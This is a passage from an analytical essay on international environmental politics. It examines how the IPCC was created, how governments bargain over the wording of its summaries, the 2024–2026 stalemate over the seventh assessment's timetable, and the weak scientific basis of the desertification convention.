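The agencies drew very different conclusions from much the same science. Hecht and Tirpak compare the National Academy's 1983 report to a flashing yellow light and the EPA's report of the same year to a red one. Most agencies opposed negotiating a convention, because senior officials thought the evidence incomplete and contradictory and expected action to be expensive. The Department of Energy dismissed the Villach report on the ground that government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects some professional rivalry as well.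 The department was producing its own assessment, which competed with the international one for the same scientists, and it had tried to promote its work at Villach with little success.

The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but suggested that governments first assess the science together. The other agencies could accept an assessment too. Some saw it as a way to "buy time", while others expected it to build agreement, as they thought the ozone assessments had done. It would also give the Department of Energy the official experts it wanted. The United States therefore proposed an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. It wanted the WMO and UNEP to run the assessment jointly because Tolba had antagonised American allies in Latin America during the ozone talks, and Washington did not want him to dominate this issue too.

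The leading government could not agree on what it wanted, so these events do not fit the crude version of the claim that regimes create the consensus. Agrawala thinks this division may have protected the panel, because no rival agency or organisation could control it alone, and all of them had more reason to accept open procedures and a respected scientist as chairman.

### Why the Toronto conference did not lead to the panel

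In May 1987 the WMO's congress of all member states asked its Executive Council to arrange "appropriate mechanisms" for further work on greenhouse gases. A week later the Council requested an intergovernmental mechanism, to be set up with UNEP, and UNEP's governing body soon agreed.

The usual account begins in June 1988, when more than 300 scientists, officials and others met in Toronto and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. That month, with much of the United States suffering from heat and drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance. Michael Oppenheimer, who took part in the Toronto conference, wrote the following year that it had given impetus to the panel's formation. According to *Creating the IPCC* (Weart, 2013), the Reagan administration preferred a body under governments'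 direct control because it feared more pronouncements like Toronto's.

| Date | Steps towards the panel | Events in the usual story |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | US agencies agree on an "intergovernmental mechanism" | |
| May–June 1987 | The WMO's congress and Executive Council act on the proposal | |
| September–November 1987 | US agencies and the WMO work on the design | Workshops at Villach and Bellagio |
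| March 1988 | The WMO invites governments to join | |
| June 1988 | | Toronto conference; Hansen's testimony |
| November 1988 | First session, in Geneva | |

The dates show that neither Toronto nor the hot summer can explain the decision to create the panel. Weart may still be right about the motive. The American Institute of Physics now says the administration feared what the AGGG's independent scientists were likely to provoke, which fits the dates. But the AGGG had only just been formed in 1986, so Washington would have been reacting to what it might say.

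The WMO's 1987 resolution covered the size, timing and impact of climate change but not what to do about it. UNEP and the WMO added policy responses to the panel's task in the summer of 1988. That autumn Malta proposed a UN resolution asking the panel to consider what a climate convention might contain, and the General Assembly adopted a version of it in December. Public alarm that year is a plausible reason for both changes, though US officials had already been debating a convention for two years.

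A rival account credits meteorologists rather than Tolba with creating the panel. Hughes reports that John Zillman traced it to debates and corridor conversations at the WMO's 1987 congress, and noted that UNEP was more interested in a convention than in a scientific panel. Zillman is right about what Tolba wanted, but Tolba's request for a convention started the argument in Washington that led to the proposal for a panel. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Our impact* gives the same order of events and describes the panel as a first step the US government felt able to support.

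The remaining disagreement is about how much was settled before the congress met. In Agrawala's account, the congress asked for "mechanisms" and the Council made the mechanism intergovernmental a week later. American pressure or talks in the corridors could explain the change of wording. These explanations may partly overlap, because N. Sundararaman, an American government scientist on loan to the WMO, helped draft the Council's resolution.

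### Why no convention followed Villach

Agrawala also considers whether governments could have negotiated a framework convention immediately after Villach, as Tolba wished. Agrawala thinks the science of climate change in 1985 was at least as strong as the science of ozone when governments signed the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than the science of acid rain in 1979.

The comparison with ozone is convincing. Chemists agreed in 1985 that CFCs destroy ozone, but their predictions of the loss kept changing, whereas the estimated range for global warming had barely changed since 1979. The comparison with acid rain is more doubtful. By 1979 the OECD programme had measured sulphur crossing borders, and Norwegian rivers were losing their fish, though scientists still argued about the cause. The scientists at Villach had better predictions than the acid rain researchers had in 1979,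 but they could not firmly attribute any damage, or even any warming, to greenhouse gases.

If Agrawala is even roughly right, strong scientific agreement is not enough to produce even a treaty as weak as the Vienna Convention. He gives political reasons why climate differed from acid rain and ozone. Coalitions of influential governments wanted agreements on acid rain and ozone before formal talks began, but no such coalition existed for climate. Serious action on climate would eventually affect every economy's energy supply, so it needed broad support from rich and poor countries. The experts at Villach came mostly from rich countries and could not speak for any government.

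These reasons are hard to separate, since the coalition may have been missing because cutting emissions looked so expensive. A convention without binding limits would itself have cost little, but governments could see from the ozone talks that a protocol might soon follow. The three cases differ in too many ways for us to tell whether a few determined governments could have obtained a convention in 1986 despite the expected costs.

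A second possibility was to let the AGGG do the preparatory work for a convention. Agrawala thinks the group's design ruled this out, because governments had no say in its priorities and did not feel they were taking part. More money would have paid for more workshops but would not have involved governments.

Agrawala also thinks governments could not have created an intergovernmental panel sooner, because the evidence in 1979 justified interest but not serious concern. Franz's comparison casts some doubt on this, since the expected range of warming was the same in 1979 as in 1985. Agrawala could reply that scientists had better reasons to trust that range by 1985, because computer models had improved and ice cores had shown that carbon dioxide fell sharply during past ice ages. Still, UNEP's success with ozone and the scientists' new willingness to advise governments probably explain the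 timing at least as well as these advances do.

The last alternative was to copy the early ozone assessments, which scientists had run with little government interference. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba in the ozone talks, told Agrawala this was impossible because "politics caught up with ozone", whereas climate change "was born in politics". Agrawala concludes that something like the IPCC was a necessity. That seems too strong a claim about the panel's actual form, which by his own account owed a good deal to a quarrel between American agencies and a wish to contain Tolba. Governments would probably have insisted on some role, though not necessarily this one.

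### What the panel added to the consensus

The design work was still centred in Washington in late 1987, but the US government never formally submitted a proposal, partly because its representative at the WMO opposed the idea. The WMO took over, and in March 1988 its secretary-general invited governments to join. Thirty countries, eleven of them developing, accepted invitations to the first session. It took place in Geneva from 9 to 11 November, according to the IPCC's *Report of the First Session*.

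The delegates elected Bolin chairman and divided the work among three groups. Britain chaired the science group, the Soviet Union the impacts group and the United States the policy responses group. American scientific agencies had wanted their country to lead the science group, but the EPA and the State Department preferred the policy group.

For the first report, 170 scientists drafted the scientific assessment in a dozen workshops, and many others reviewed it. The drafters predicted that if emissions continued as usual, global temperature would rise faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. They kept the earlier estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. They expected to need another decade before they could be confident that greenhouse gases had caused the warming so far.

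The consensus on how much warming to expect existed before governments created the panel. The US National Academy had published the same range as the panel nine years before the panel's first session. Bodies with very different aims had since repeated it, including the EPA, which wanted action, and a conference sponsored by a UN agency that wanted a treaty. Governments had paid for much of the underlying research, so political support probably helped the consensus form, but the estimate is hard to attribute to any one sponsor's wishes.

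The panel had more influence on how scientists compared gases. Negotiators who wanted to trade a cut in methane against a cut in carbon dioxide needed a common unit. The 1990 report offered an index called global warming potential, which combines how strongly a gas traps heat with how long it stays in the air. The index cannot be purely scientific, because the user has to decide how far ahead to look. Over 20 years, a powerful but short-lived gas may matter more than a weak gas that lasts for centuries, but over 500 years it may matter less. As with critical loads for acid rain, policymakers' needs helped produce agreement on a measure.

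The report may also have sounded more certain than the researchers were. The American Institute of Physics describes several surveys of climate experts from the early 1990s. Most respondents thought their understanding was poor and the future even less certain than the report suggested, at least as the news media described it. But a majority expected significant warming, and only about one in ten felt fairly confident that there would be none. Roughly two thirds thought governments had enough evidence to start taking precautions.

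Some of the panel's founders wanted delay, but its science report appeared within two years and made it harder to argue that uncertainty justified waiting. The American Institute of Physics says the panel's rules, which required every government to accept the wording, were meant as "a recipe for paralysis". In 2013 Weart had written only that they perhaps were. Hecht and Tirpak report that some American agencies wanted delay and others wanted a convention, which supports Weart's more cautious version.

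The panel's policy advice was less awkward for Washington. The panel recommended starting with measures "that can be justified immediately even in the face of significant uncertainties", which closely resembles the Bush administration's "no regrets" policy that governments should take only steps worthwhile for other reasons. The science in the 1990 report therefore passes the independence test more clearly than the policy advice does.

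### From the first report to the Rio convention

Hecht and Tirpak say the panel's scientific report triggered the process that led to the convention. This is true of the formal negotiations, but preparations had begun earlier. In December 1988 the General Assembly had asked for possible elements of a convention, and in October 1989, ten months before the panel approved its report, UNEP and the WMO set up a small task force on the subject. In November 1990 the Second World Climate Conference, influenced by the report, called for action. The General Assembly then established the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee (INC), which first met in February 1991.

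States adopted the climate convention on 9 May 1992, and 155 signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June, according to *A Brief History of the Framework Convention on Climate Change*. They promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but did not specify that level. Western European governments had wanted binding limits on emissions, but the United States refused. The convention contained only a non-binding aim to return emissions to their 1990 level by 2000.

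The change-of-position test gives mixed results. Most American agencies opposed negotiations in 1986, yet the United States hosted the first round in 1991. The panel's report may have helped, but Congress had been pressing the White House since 1986, and George Bush had promised during the 1988 election campaign to act on the greenhouse effect. These pressures explain America's willingness to negotiate about as well as the report does. The American position on binding limits hardly changed, and Hecht and Tirpak say studies of economic costs greatly influenced the country's policymakers.

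Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, is a better example of a leader whom scientists persuaded. A chemist by training, she called global warming a key issue in September 1988, after scientists had briefed her. The panel had not yet met, so it cannot have changed her mind. Her concern also committed Britain to little. When ministers from 66 nations discussed freezing emissions at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in 1989, Britain joined the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union in opposing a firm deadline.

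### Haas's and Ripert's readings of the panel

Haas thinks governments used the IPCC to regain control over the scientists. He notes that member states elect its chairman and so can keep out effective members of the epistemic community. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* draws on work by Haas and David McCabe to argue that the United States wanted more control over any decision to act. The United States reportedly used its chairmanship of the policy group to advertise American efforts and argue that nothing further was urgent.

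The main difficulty for this reading is that governments elected Bolin when they had the power to exclude him. He had directed the assessment behind the Villach conference and sat on the AGGG, so few people belonged more clearly to the community that governments supposedly wanted to restrain. Skodvin also suggests that American control of the policy group had a useful side effect. Governments could argue there about a future convention when they had no other forum for it, which may have kept some political pressure away from the science group.

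Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the INC until 1993, thought membership in the panel had taught officials about climate change and made them more willing to negotiate. He told Agrawala the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the panel. He also said the policy group's discussions had saved the INC from starting from scratch. His is the best testimony that officials learned in the way Haas's theory describes, although they did so through a body that Haas distrusted.

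Agrawala gives Ripert's opinion extra weight because he was not a scientist with a stake in the panel and France had little political interest in the issue. But Ripert had chaired the panel's committee on participation by developing countries, so he was judging an effort he had taken part in. The number of countries outside the OECD that attended rose from 14 at the first session to 48 in 1990, but this does not show that their delegates learned anything or changed their governments' positions.

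Brazil and Mexico are a problem for Ripert's explanation. They distrusted the panel, partly because developing countries had played such a small role in its first assessment, and they saw climate change as a question of economic development as well as science. They would negotiate seriously only if the talks moved away from the panel, so they pressed for the General Assembly to take charge. Tolba had hoped to keep the talks in the small task force, where he and the WMO could work with the panel's experts, but the United States eventually supported Brazil and Mexico.

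Haas focuses mainly on why governments wanted an intergovernmental panel, and Ripert on how membership affected them, so both could be right. The American agencies that hoped to buy time fit Haas's reading, and many of the officials who attended may have learned what Ripert says they did. But they disagree about whether the panel delayed a treaty. If a coalition for a convention had existed in 1986, two years of preparation and two more of assessment would have been a real loss. Agrawala found no such coalition, which suggests that the delay did little harm and that the meetings may have helped build support for a convention.

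## How governments bargain over the wording of climate reports

When governments created the IPCC, they kept the right to approve the summary of every report it publishes. Any member state, whether it exports oil or fears flooding from the sea, can hold up any sentence of a summary. An IPCC summary is therefore a consensus statement that diplomats have negotiated.

### How a report is made

Each assessment has three main volumes, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. Scientists write them, but governments take part at every stage.

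| Stage | Scientists | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Draft it at a planning meeting | Approve it in plenary |
| Authors | The panel's elected Bureau selects them | Nominate candidates and elect the Bureau |
| Review | Revise the drafts after each of three rounds of comments | Comment in the second and third rounds |
| Chapters | Write them | Accept them as a whole |
| Summary for Policymakers | Draft it and attend the session | Approve it line by line, by consensus |

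The rules require the summary to be consistent with the chapters, so an author can object to a sentence that the chapters contradict. Authors find it harder to resist deletions, because a shorter summary is still consistent with the chapters. Authors sometimes adjust a chapter afterwards to match the approved wording, and the panel publishes a list of these changes.

Few governments use their powers fully. In *Governments*, a chapter on the member states' role, Hughes reports that only half of the 195 members regularly send representatives to plenary sessions and about a quarter take an active part. She counted the interventions at a 2010 session in Busan and found that ten countries made 64% of them, led by the United States with 50, Switzerland with 43 and Saudi Arabia with 33. To influence a text, a delegation needs people who have read the drafts and know the procedure, and many poorer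 countries cannot spare them.

The election of the Bureau also matters. In 2002 Robert Watson, who had led the ozone assessments, lost his bid for a second term as the panel's chair. George W. Bush's administration opposed him because he advocated action on climate change, though there was also a case for a chair from a developing country. Watson's defeat fits Haas's suspicions about these elections much better than Bolin's victory in 1988.

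### What two summaries left out

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described the session that month in a published letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* He wrote that delegates removed almost three quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation because they would accept only wording that made no government uncomfortable, and that one or two countries could sometimes get an example removed.

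The approved summary states that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set binding emission limits for industrial countries, "offers lessons" on matters such as participation and environmental effectiveness, but the lessons themselves appear only in the underlying chapter. According to the chapter, the protocol was less successful than intended, partly because some industrial countries stayed out or missed their targets and others received credit for reductions that would have happened anyway.

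Delegates in Berlin also removed graphs that grouped emissions by country income. The graphs showed emissions growing rapidly in middle-income countries, some of which feared that the categories would weaken the climate convention's division between developed and developing states. The graphs remained in the report's longer technical summary. Stavins was defending his own text, but readers can check his complaint by comparing the published summary with the chapter.

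The next assessment's summary on cutting emissions also lost wording on fossil fuels, according to Hai (2025) in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*. The final draft referred to "the phase-out of fossil fuels". China proposed a phase-down of unabated coal power instead, while Saudi Arabia and India asked for the phrase to be deleted. The published summary uses "phase-out" once, about "emissions-intensive facilities".

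The written comments show what these governments wanted but do not prove that their requests caused the change, though Hai concludes that lobbying by fossil-fuel producers did. The omission was useful at the 2023 climate talks, where the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding, claimed there was "no science" behind the demand for a phase-out. A spokesperson said the country was only quoting the science.

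### Hai's map of the disagreements

Hai examined whether such disputes follow a pattern, using the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's accounts of the sessions that approved six summaries, three from the Fifth Assessment Report (2013–14) and three from the Sixth (2021–23). The Bulletin is an independent reporting service that names speakers, unlike the panel's own draft session reports. Germany and France criticised the panel's omission of names in March 2026, according to the Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026).

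He linked each recorded dispute to the draft sentence that prompted it. For example, when India and Saudi Arabia proposed changing one sentence and New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Ireland objected, he recorded the first two as opposing the draft wording and the other four as supporting it. His data cover 574 statements and 86 countries, or 3,655 country pairs. The article gives no total for interventions.

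Hai used an *ideal-point model* to turn these records into positions on a single line for every country and every draft sentence. The model assumes that a country defends sentences close to its own position, asks for changes to those far away, and stays silent on those in between. If a sentence sits at 0.9, for example, a country at 1 would defend it, one at −0.7 would object, and one at 0.2 would say nothing. Hai could observe only these responses, so he estimated the positions that best account for them. He fixed Germany at 1 and Saudi Arabia at −1 to give the line a scale.

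Countries' IPCC positions ranged from those of old industrial countries such as the United States at one end to those of India and other emerging economies at the other, with large emitters at both ends. Hai had expected one division between large emitters and vulnerable countries, and another among the large emitters over who should bear the cost of cuts. The second was much stronger. Countries' voting records in the UN General Assembly explained 48% of the variation in their IPCC positions, while their total emissions explained 13%.

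Hai concludes that states argue over the science in line with their bargaining positions in the climate talks. His main measure of those positions, General Assembly votes, is indirect because the votes reflect a country's general attitude to an American-led world order. He also repeated the analysis of pairs of countries using another scholar's estimates of positions in the climate talks, and reports that the results held.

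A bigger problem is that countries that say little can look neutral. Small countries cluster in the middle of the line, and Hai acknowledges that this is probably because they lack staff, not because their opinions are moderate. A Pacific island state might want far stronger wording throughout and still look neutral because its only delegate was in another room. The method may therefore understate the division between polluters and vulnerable countries, which is the one that appeared weak in the results.

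### Whether certainty calms the dispute

Hai then asked whether governments argue less over findings that scientists consider more certain. IPCC authors attach a level of confidence or likelihood to almost every statement, and he converted these levels to a four-step scale. For each statement, he scored a pair of countries 100 if they agreed, −100 if they disagreed and 0 if they did not interact. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 statements and disagreed on 22, so their average score over 574 statements is about −1.4.

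Countries that were further apart in their UN votes disagreed more. Each standard deviation of distance lowered the score by about 0.21. This effect shrank by 0.029 with each step of uncertainty, so it was about 0.09 weaker for the least certain statements than for the most certain. (One sentence in the article calls the 0.029 coefficient negative, but it is positive in the results table and in the rest of the argument.) Differences in total emissions had no detectable effect at any level of certainty.

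Governments with opposed politics therefore argued slightly more over well-established findings. Hai's explanation is that large emitters can unite behind vague wording while the science is uncertain, because they all gain from weaker demands. Once the science is firm, they have only blame left to fight about. If he is right, scientists who hope that certainty will end political conflict over their findings will be disappointed.

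The evidence for this explanation is thin. For the countries furthest apart, the predicted difference between very certain and very uncertain statements is 0.37 percentage points, which for the United States and Saudi Arabia would mean two fewer disagreements out of 574 statements. Hai calls that estimate noisy and the evidence for his two hypotheses mixed. The calculation also covers all pairs of countries, so it applies to politically distant countries in general, not large polluters specifically. Both assessments date from a time when the main findings were already firm, so testing whether growing certainty changed the conflict would require comparable records from the 1990s.

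Hai measured who objected to a draft and who defended it, but not how far the final wording moved. He shows that governments thought the summaries were worth fighting over, and they probably would not have thought so if official statements of science had no political effect.

### Agreement among the researchers themselves

If governments had created the consensus through these negotiations, it should be much weaker in research papers, which don't need government approval. Several scholars have measured the consensus in those papers.

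In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on global climate change published between 1993 and 2003. She judged that three quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that humans were warming the climate. The rest dealt with methods or past climates and took no position, and none of the 928 disagreed.

John Cook and colleagues used a larger sample in 2013. Volunteers read 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 and rated each for its position on human-caused warming. They found no position in 66.4%, endorsement in 32.6%, rejection in 0.7% and uncertainty in 0.3%. Among the abstracts with a position, 97.1% endorsed human causation. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers. Most did not reply, but among the papers that authors rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed human causation.

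Critics disputed the 97% figure. David Legates and colleagues counted only 41 abstracts, about 0.3% of the sample, that explicitly attributed most of the recent warming to humans. The economist Richard Tol argued that the sample was unrepresentative and the ratings inconsistent, though he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human causation. Legates's objection is fair if the 97% is supposed to describe explicit statements about *most* of the warming. It is much weaker as evidence of dissent, because researchers seldom restate in an abstract what they and their readers take for granted. If researchers seriously disagreed, there should also be many abstracts rejecting human causation, and Cook's volunteers found fewer than a hundred.

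In 2021, Mark Lynas and colleagues looked directly for papers sceptical of human-caused warming. They found four in a random sample of 3,000, drawn from more than 88,000 papers published since 2012.

These counts cannot completely rule out influence from the IPCC, since climate researchers read its reports and all three samples begin after the first report. But a government that removed a sentence from a summary had no power over the thousands of authors and journals in the samples. The counts also concern only one proposition, that humans are warming the climate. They don't measure whether researchers agree on how quickly to give up fossil fuels or which countries should do so first.

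The approved summaries have also become more certain about human influence on the climate. Hai's comparison of their wording shows that they treated it as uncertain in 1990 and called it "unequivocal" in 2021. Oil exporters had to consent to "unequivocal" under the same rule that let them keep the phase-out of fossil fuels out of the text. So bargaining has apparently had little effect on the finding researchers agree on most, and much more on passages about who should act and how.

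### Caution before the governments arrive

Authors may weaken a report before any delegate sees it. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared past climate predictions with later observations and argued that scientists underestimate change more often than they exaggerate it. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms of restraint and scepticism, which make a dramatic claim seem less scientific than a modest one.

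The 2007 assessment, for example, projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. It left out possible rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the scientists who wrote it thought the models were too poor to estimate them. The 2013 assessment included an estimate for ice flow and projected a rise of 26 to 82 cm, though the ranges also differ because they rest on different scenarios. The 2007 assessment stated the omission openly, but readers who saw only the range would have thought the danger smaller than the scientists knew it might be.

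Scientific restraint is hard to tell from fear of governments, because an author may soften a sentence in the same way for either reason. Newell's finding of self-censorship suggests that some authors do soften sentences to get them through the plenary. But the prospect of government approval does not always add caution. The panel's first report kept the range of warming that scientists had estimated before the panel existed.

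In either case the bias runs against the suspicion that scientists exaggerate to please sponsors who want a treaty.

Governments can also influence the chapters through the outline, which determines what the authors must cover. In February 2025 they agreed on the outlines for the seventh assessment in Hangzhou, China. According to Portfolio's Hungarian-language report *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025), Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the panel, complained that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in the working documents. Authors can still cite studies of fossil fuels if the outline omits the term, but they may have less room to discuss them. The effect will be visible only when the chapters appear, and it will be on which parts of the research the panel presents rather than on what the researchers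 found.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

A government can also weaken a report without changing its wording, by delaying it until it is too late to be useful. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries will review their collective progress at a "global stocktake" that ends at the climate talks in late 2028. The scientists who lead the seventh assessment proposed to finish all three volumes by September 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), governments failed to agree on a timetable at six sessions in a row between January 2024 and October 2026, when the chair, Jim Skea, suspended a meeting in Addis Ababa. Robert Vautard, one of the scientists leading the assessment, told Reuters that governments normally approve such timetables in minutes.

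India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have been among the loudest supporters of publishing the second and third volumes after the stocktake. They publicly cite fairness and quality. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, argues in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a quick process would exclude scientists from countries with fewer resources. Russia's economy ministry applied the claim that regimes create the consensus to the IPCC itself, saying that tying the reports to UN negotiations risked using science "to advance a predetermined climate policy agenda".

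Opponents see the argument as a stalling tactic by states that expect unwelcome findings. The Least Developed Countries have the fewest scientists to spare, so they should support a slower pace if capacity is the main issue. But Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) quotes the chair of their negotiating group, who called the delay "a betrayal to vulnerable developing countries". Their protest shows that developing countries do not all want the slower timetable. It does not prove that Kenya's concern is insincere, because the Least Developed Countries also suffer most from climate change and may accept less participation in return for earlier reports.

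The faster timetable would also help the stocktake less than its supporters suggest. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options still under discussion in Addis Ababa. Two would complete the assessment in 2028 and two in 2029, but under all four, only the volume on physical science would be ready by the time the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The other two volumes could still inform the political talks that follow.

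### A sponsor leaves

In January 2024 the United States was leading the developed countries' push for a shorter timetable, according to people familiar with the talks cited in the Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*. After Donald Trump returned to office, American envoys stayed away from the February 2025 session in Hangzhou, and in January 2026 the United States, which had been the panel's largest funder, left it.

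Governments had already failed to agree twice while the United States was still taking part, so the American exit did not start the deadlock. But it removed a powerful member of the group that wanted early reports. After the exit, European governments lobbied China for support at the climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, because China had earlier opposed the faster schedule but does not fully share the position of India and Saudi Arabia, according to UA.News' *Europeans seek China’s support for IPCC climate reports*.

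The panel's finances have suffered more clearly. Governments left Addis Ababa without a budget. *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion article in Bianet by a long-standing participant, warns that the panel's trust fund could run out by 2028. The American withdrawal is only part of the cause. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said in March 2026 that spending had exceeded contributions for the past few years. The panel planned to discuss the timetable and the budget again in an online session on 1–3 December.

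The scientific work has continued despite the loss of its largest sponsor. Governments agreed on the outlines at the session the Americans skipped, and that August the panel appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries (IPCC 2026). Within two years the United States went from demanding faster reports to leaving the panel, but the research on human-caused warming did not reverse. If the consensus had depended on its main sponsor's wishes, it should have shown some strain by now, at least among American researchers.

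Two years may be too short for this test, since most of the studies the authors are now reviewing began under earlier budgets. The panel does no research of its own, so its money troubles threaten the publication of an official statement rather than the scientific agreement behind it. Deep cuts to satellites, ocean measurements or modelling groups would threaten that agreement more, because researchers would have less new evidence to settle open questions.

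## Desertification, forests and comparisons across many treaties

On acid rain, Mediterranean pollution, the ozone layer and climate change, scientists reached some agreement and governments signed a treaty. These four cases are therefore a poor sample for deciding whether consensus produces treaties. Desertification and forests turned out differently. In 1994 governments adopted a convention on desertification, the degradation of land in dry regions, although researchers still disagreed about its causes and extent. Governments had decades of international assessments of forests but never agreed on a global treaty.

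### Why famous successes are a biased sample

To find out whether consensus makes a treaty more likely, a scholar has to compare issues that had a consensus with issues that did not. The well-known treaties do not allow this comparison. In the invented example of 100 environmental issues, a scholar who studied only the 34 with both consensus and a treaty would find scientific consensus in every case, even though consensus had no effect on whether a treaty was made. The scholar would miss the 16 issues with consensus but no treaty and the 16 with a treaty but no consensus.

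Failures are also harder to study. A treaty has a text, a date, a secretariat with files, and former negotiators to interview. Governments that decide against a treaty leave fewer records, and nobody knows how many issues they never considered. In *Science and international environmental policy*, Dimitrov (2006) criticizes research on cooperation for concentrating on how agreements came about and ignoring issues without one. To include such issues, he compares the regimes on ozone and air pollution with forests and coral reefs, which have no comparable regime.

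A single success can still be informative if it is well documented. The history of acid rain shows that reports of dying forests changed West German policy, but it cannot show how often similar reports have had no effect on policy.

### The advancing desert and the 1977 conference

The French geographer André Aubréville introduced desertification as a scientific concept in 1949, when he wrote that new deserts were forming in places with 700 to 1,500 mm of rain a year. In 1972 the US Agency for International Development claimed that the desert was advancing by as much as 30 miles a year in places along a 2,000-mile front. Corell (1996), in *The Failure of Scientific Expertise to Influence the Desertification Negotiations*, notes that the agency gave no source for this claim. After severe droughts in western and eastern Africa, the UN General Assembly called in 1974 for a conference on desertification,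 which met in Nairobi in 1977.

*The conceptual matrix of the UNCCD* (2005) describes the conference as a case of consensual knowledge, with a large scientific contribution and no major political dispute. The conference's plan of action defined desertification as a loss of the land's biological potential, and said the popular image of a desert frontier advancing over neighboring fields was generally wrong.

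This consensus was shallow. A 1983 review found more than a hundred definitions of desertification in the literature. Corell describes three schools of thought about its causes. Some researchers mainly blamed overgrazing, poor irrigation and other human misuse of land. Others thought rainfall explained most of the observed changes, and that vegetation would recover when good rains returned. A third group thought land deteriorated when misuse coincided with drought. The disagreement mattered for policy because a treaty can change farming practices but not rainfall.

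The plan of action was not binding, and governments hardly carried it out. UNEP was responsible for coordinating the work, and in 1984 its director, Mostafa Tolba, concluded that the effort had failed. A 1990 evaluation mainly blamed a lack of political commitment among both affected countries and donors. If the conference expressed a scientific consensus, this failure is evidence against the simple claim that governments follow once scientists agree.

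The conference had a more lasting effect on the politics of aid. A consultative group called DESCON was created in 1977 to help UNEP raise money, and developing countries saw it as a source of funds. According to *25 years of growing together*, published by the UNCCD secretariat, the group made donors aware of desertification, and its discussions later formed part of the basis for the treaty's financial negotiations.

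### UNEP's estimates and the evidence from the Sahel

Agenda 21, the programme of action that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, states that desertification affects about a sixth of the world's population, 70% of all drylands and a quarter of the world's land. Such figures came from global assessments by UNEP, which was also responsible for the programme to solve the problem.

The definition of desertification affected the estimate. In 1990 an expert meeting convened by UNEP defined it as land degradation in dry areas "resulting from adverse human impact". Corell points out that UNEP had an interest in this interpretation, since its programme made sense only if people were causing the damage. Over the following year "mainly" was added before "adverse". At Rio, governments settled on "various factors, including climatic variations and human activities", which removed the claim that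 people were the main cause.

The definition of desertification had also widened from arid and semi-arid land to include dry sub-humid areas, which made more countries eligible for any future aid. Suppose a region has 200 million hectares of arid and semi-arid land and 100 million hectares of dry sub-humid land, and half of each is degraded. The wider definition raises the estimate of degraded land from 100 to 150 million hectares without any change in the land itself.

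The geographers David Thomas and Nick Middleton argued in their 1994 book *Desertification: Exploding the Myth* that the global figures on desertification rested on poor data and that UNEP had helped to sustain the myth of a spreading desert. The Swedish researcher Ulf Helldén had written in 1991 that the data were insufficient to show a long-term, mainly man-made trend towards desert conditions in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

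To find such a trend, researchers have to separate damage to the land from the effect of a dry year. Suppose a pasture produces 900 kg of grass per hectare in a year with 450 mm of rain and 400 kg in a year with 200 mm. The yield fell by more than half, but the pasture produced 2 kg per hectare for every millimetre of rain in both years, so there is no sign of damage. If the rain returns to 450 mm and the pasture produces only 600 kg, the land has probably deteriorated.

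Satellites made this comparison possible for the whole Sahel because they record how green the land is every year. In 1991 Compton Tucker and colleagues reported in *Science* that the southern edge of the Sahara had moved back and forth with the rains during the 1980s. Research in Sudan had also found no steady advance of sand dunes, and vegetation there depended heavily on rainfall. *Desertification*, citing a 2016 book by Roy Behnke and Michael Mortimore, reports that later research has refuted the claim of a rapidly encroaching desert. Observers had mistaken the normal fluctuations of a dry environment for lasting damage.

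This evidence is strong against the idea that deserts are advancing but weaker against the claim that land is deteriorating in particular places. A satellite that measures greenness may not distinguish good pasture from shrubs that cattle cannot eat. *Desertification* also accepts that declining productivity is a real problem in some regions.

### The bargain at Rio

Before the Rio summit, African governments demanded a convention and a fund for desertification. The United States and the European Community were reluctant, pointing to the failure of the 1977 plan and doubting that a collection of local problems needed a global treaty. But industrial countries wanted a convention on forests, which many developing countries opposed. Diplomats proposed a trade in which each side would accept the convention the other wanted.

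The bargain was hard to carry out at the summit. African governments pressed their case with the support of other developing countries, and the United States eventually backed them. The European Community then gave way too, and the conference asked the General Assembly to set up negotiations on desertification.

The United States and the European Community both changed their positions, but Corell's account does not link either change to a scientific finding. The evidence of an advancing desert was, if anything, weaker in 1992 than it had seemed in 1977. African governments' demand for the treaty, the proposed trade over forests and the isolation of the Europeans explain the decision better. Developing countries also wanted a treaty to balance the conventions on climate and biodiversity, which they saw as mainly concerns of rich countries.

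Governments negotiated the Convention to Combat Desertification in five sessions between May 1993 and June 1994. African delegations had hoped for new money and new institutions to manage it, while the OECD countries preferred to use existing aid more efficiently. The main financial questions were still open when the last session ended. The OECD countries had therefore accepted a treaty they did not want without committing to much extra spending.

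### Why the experts had little influence

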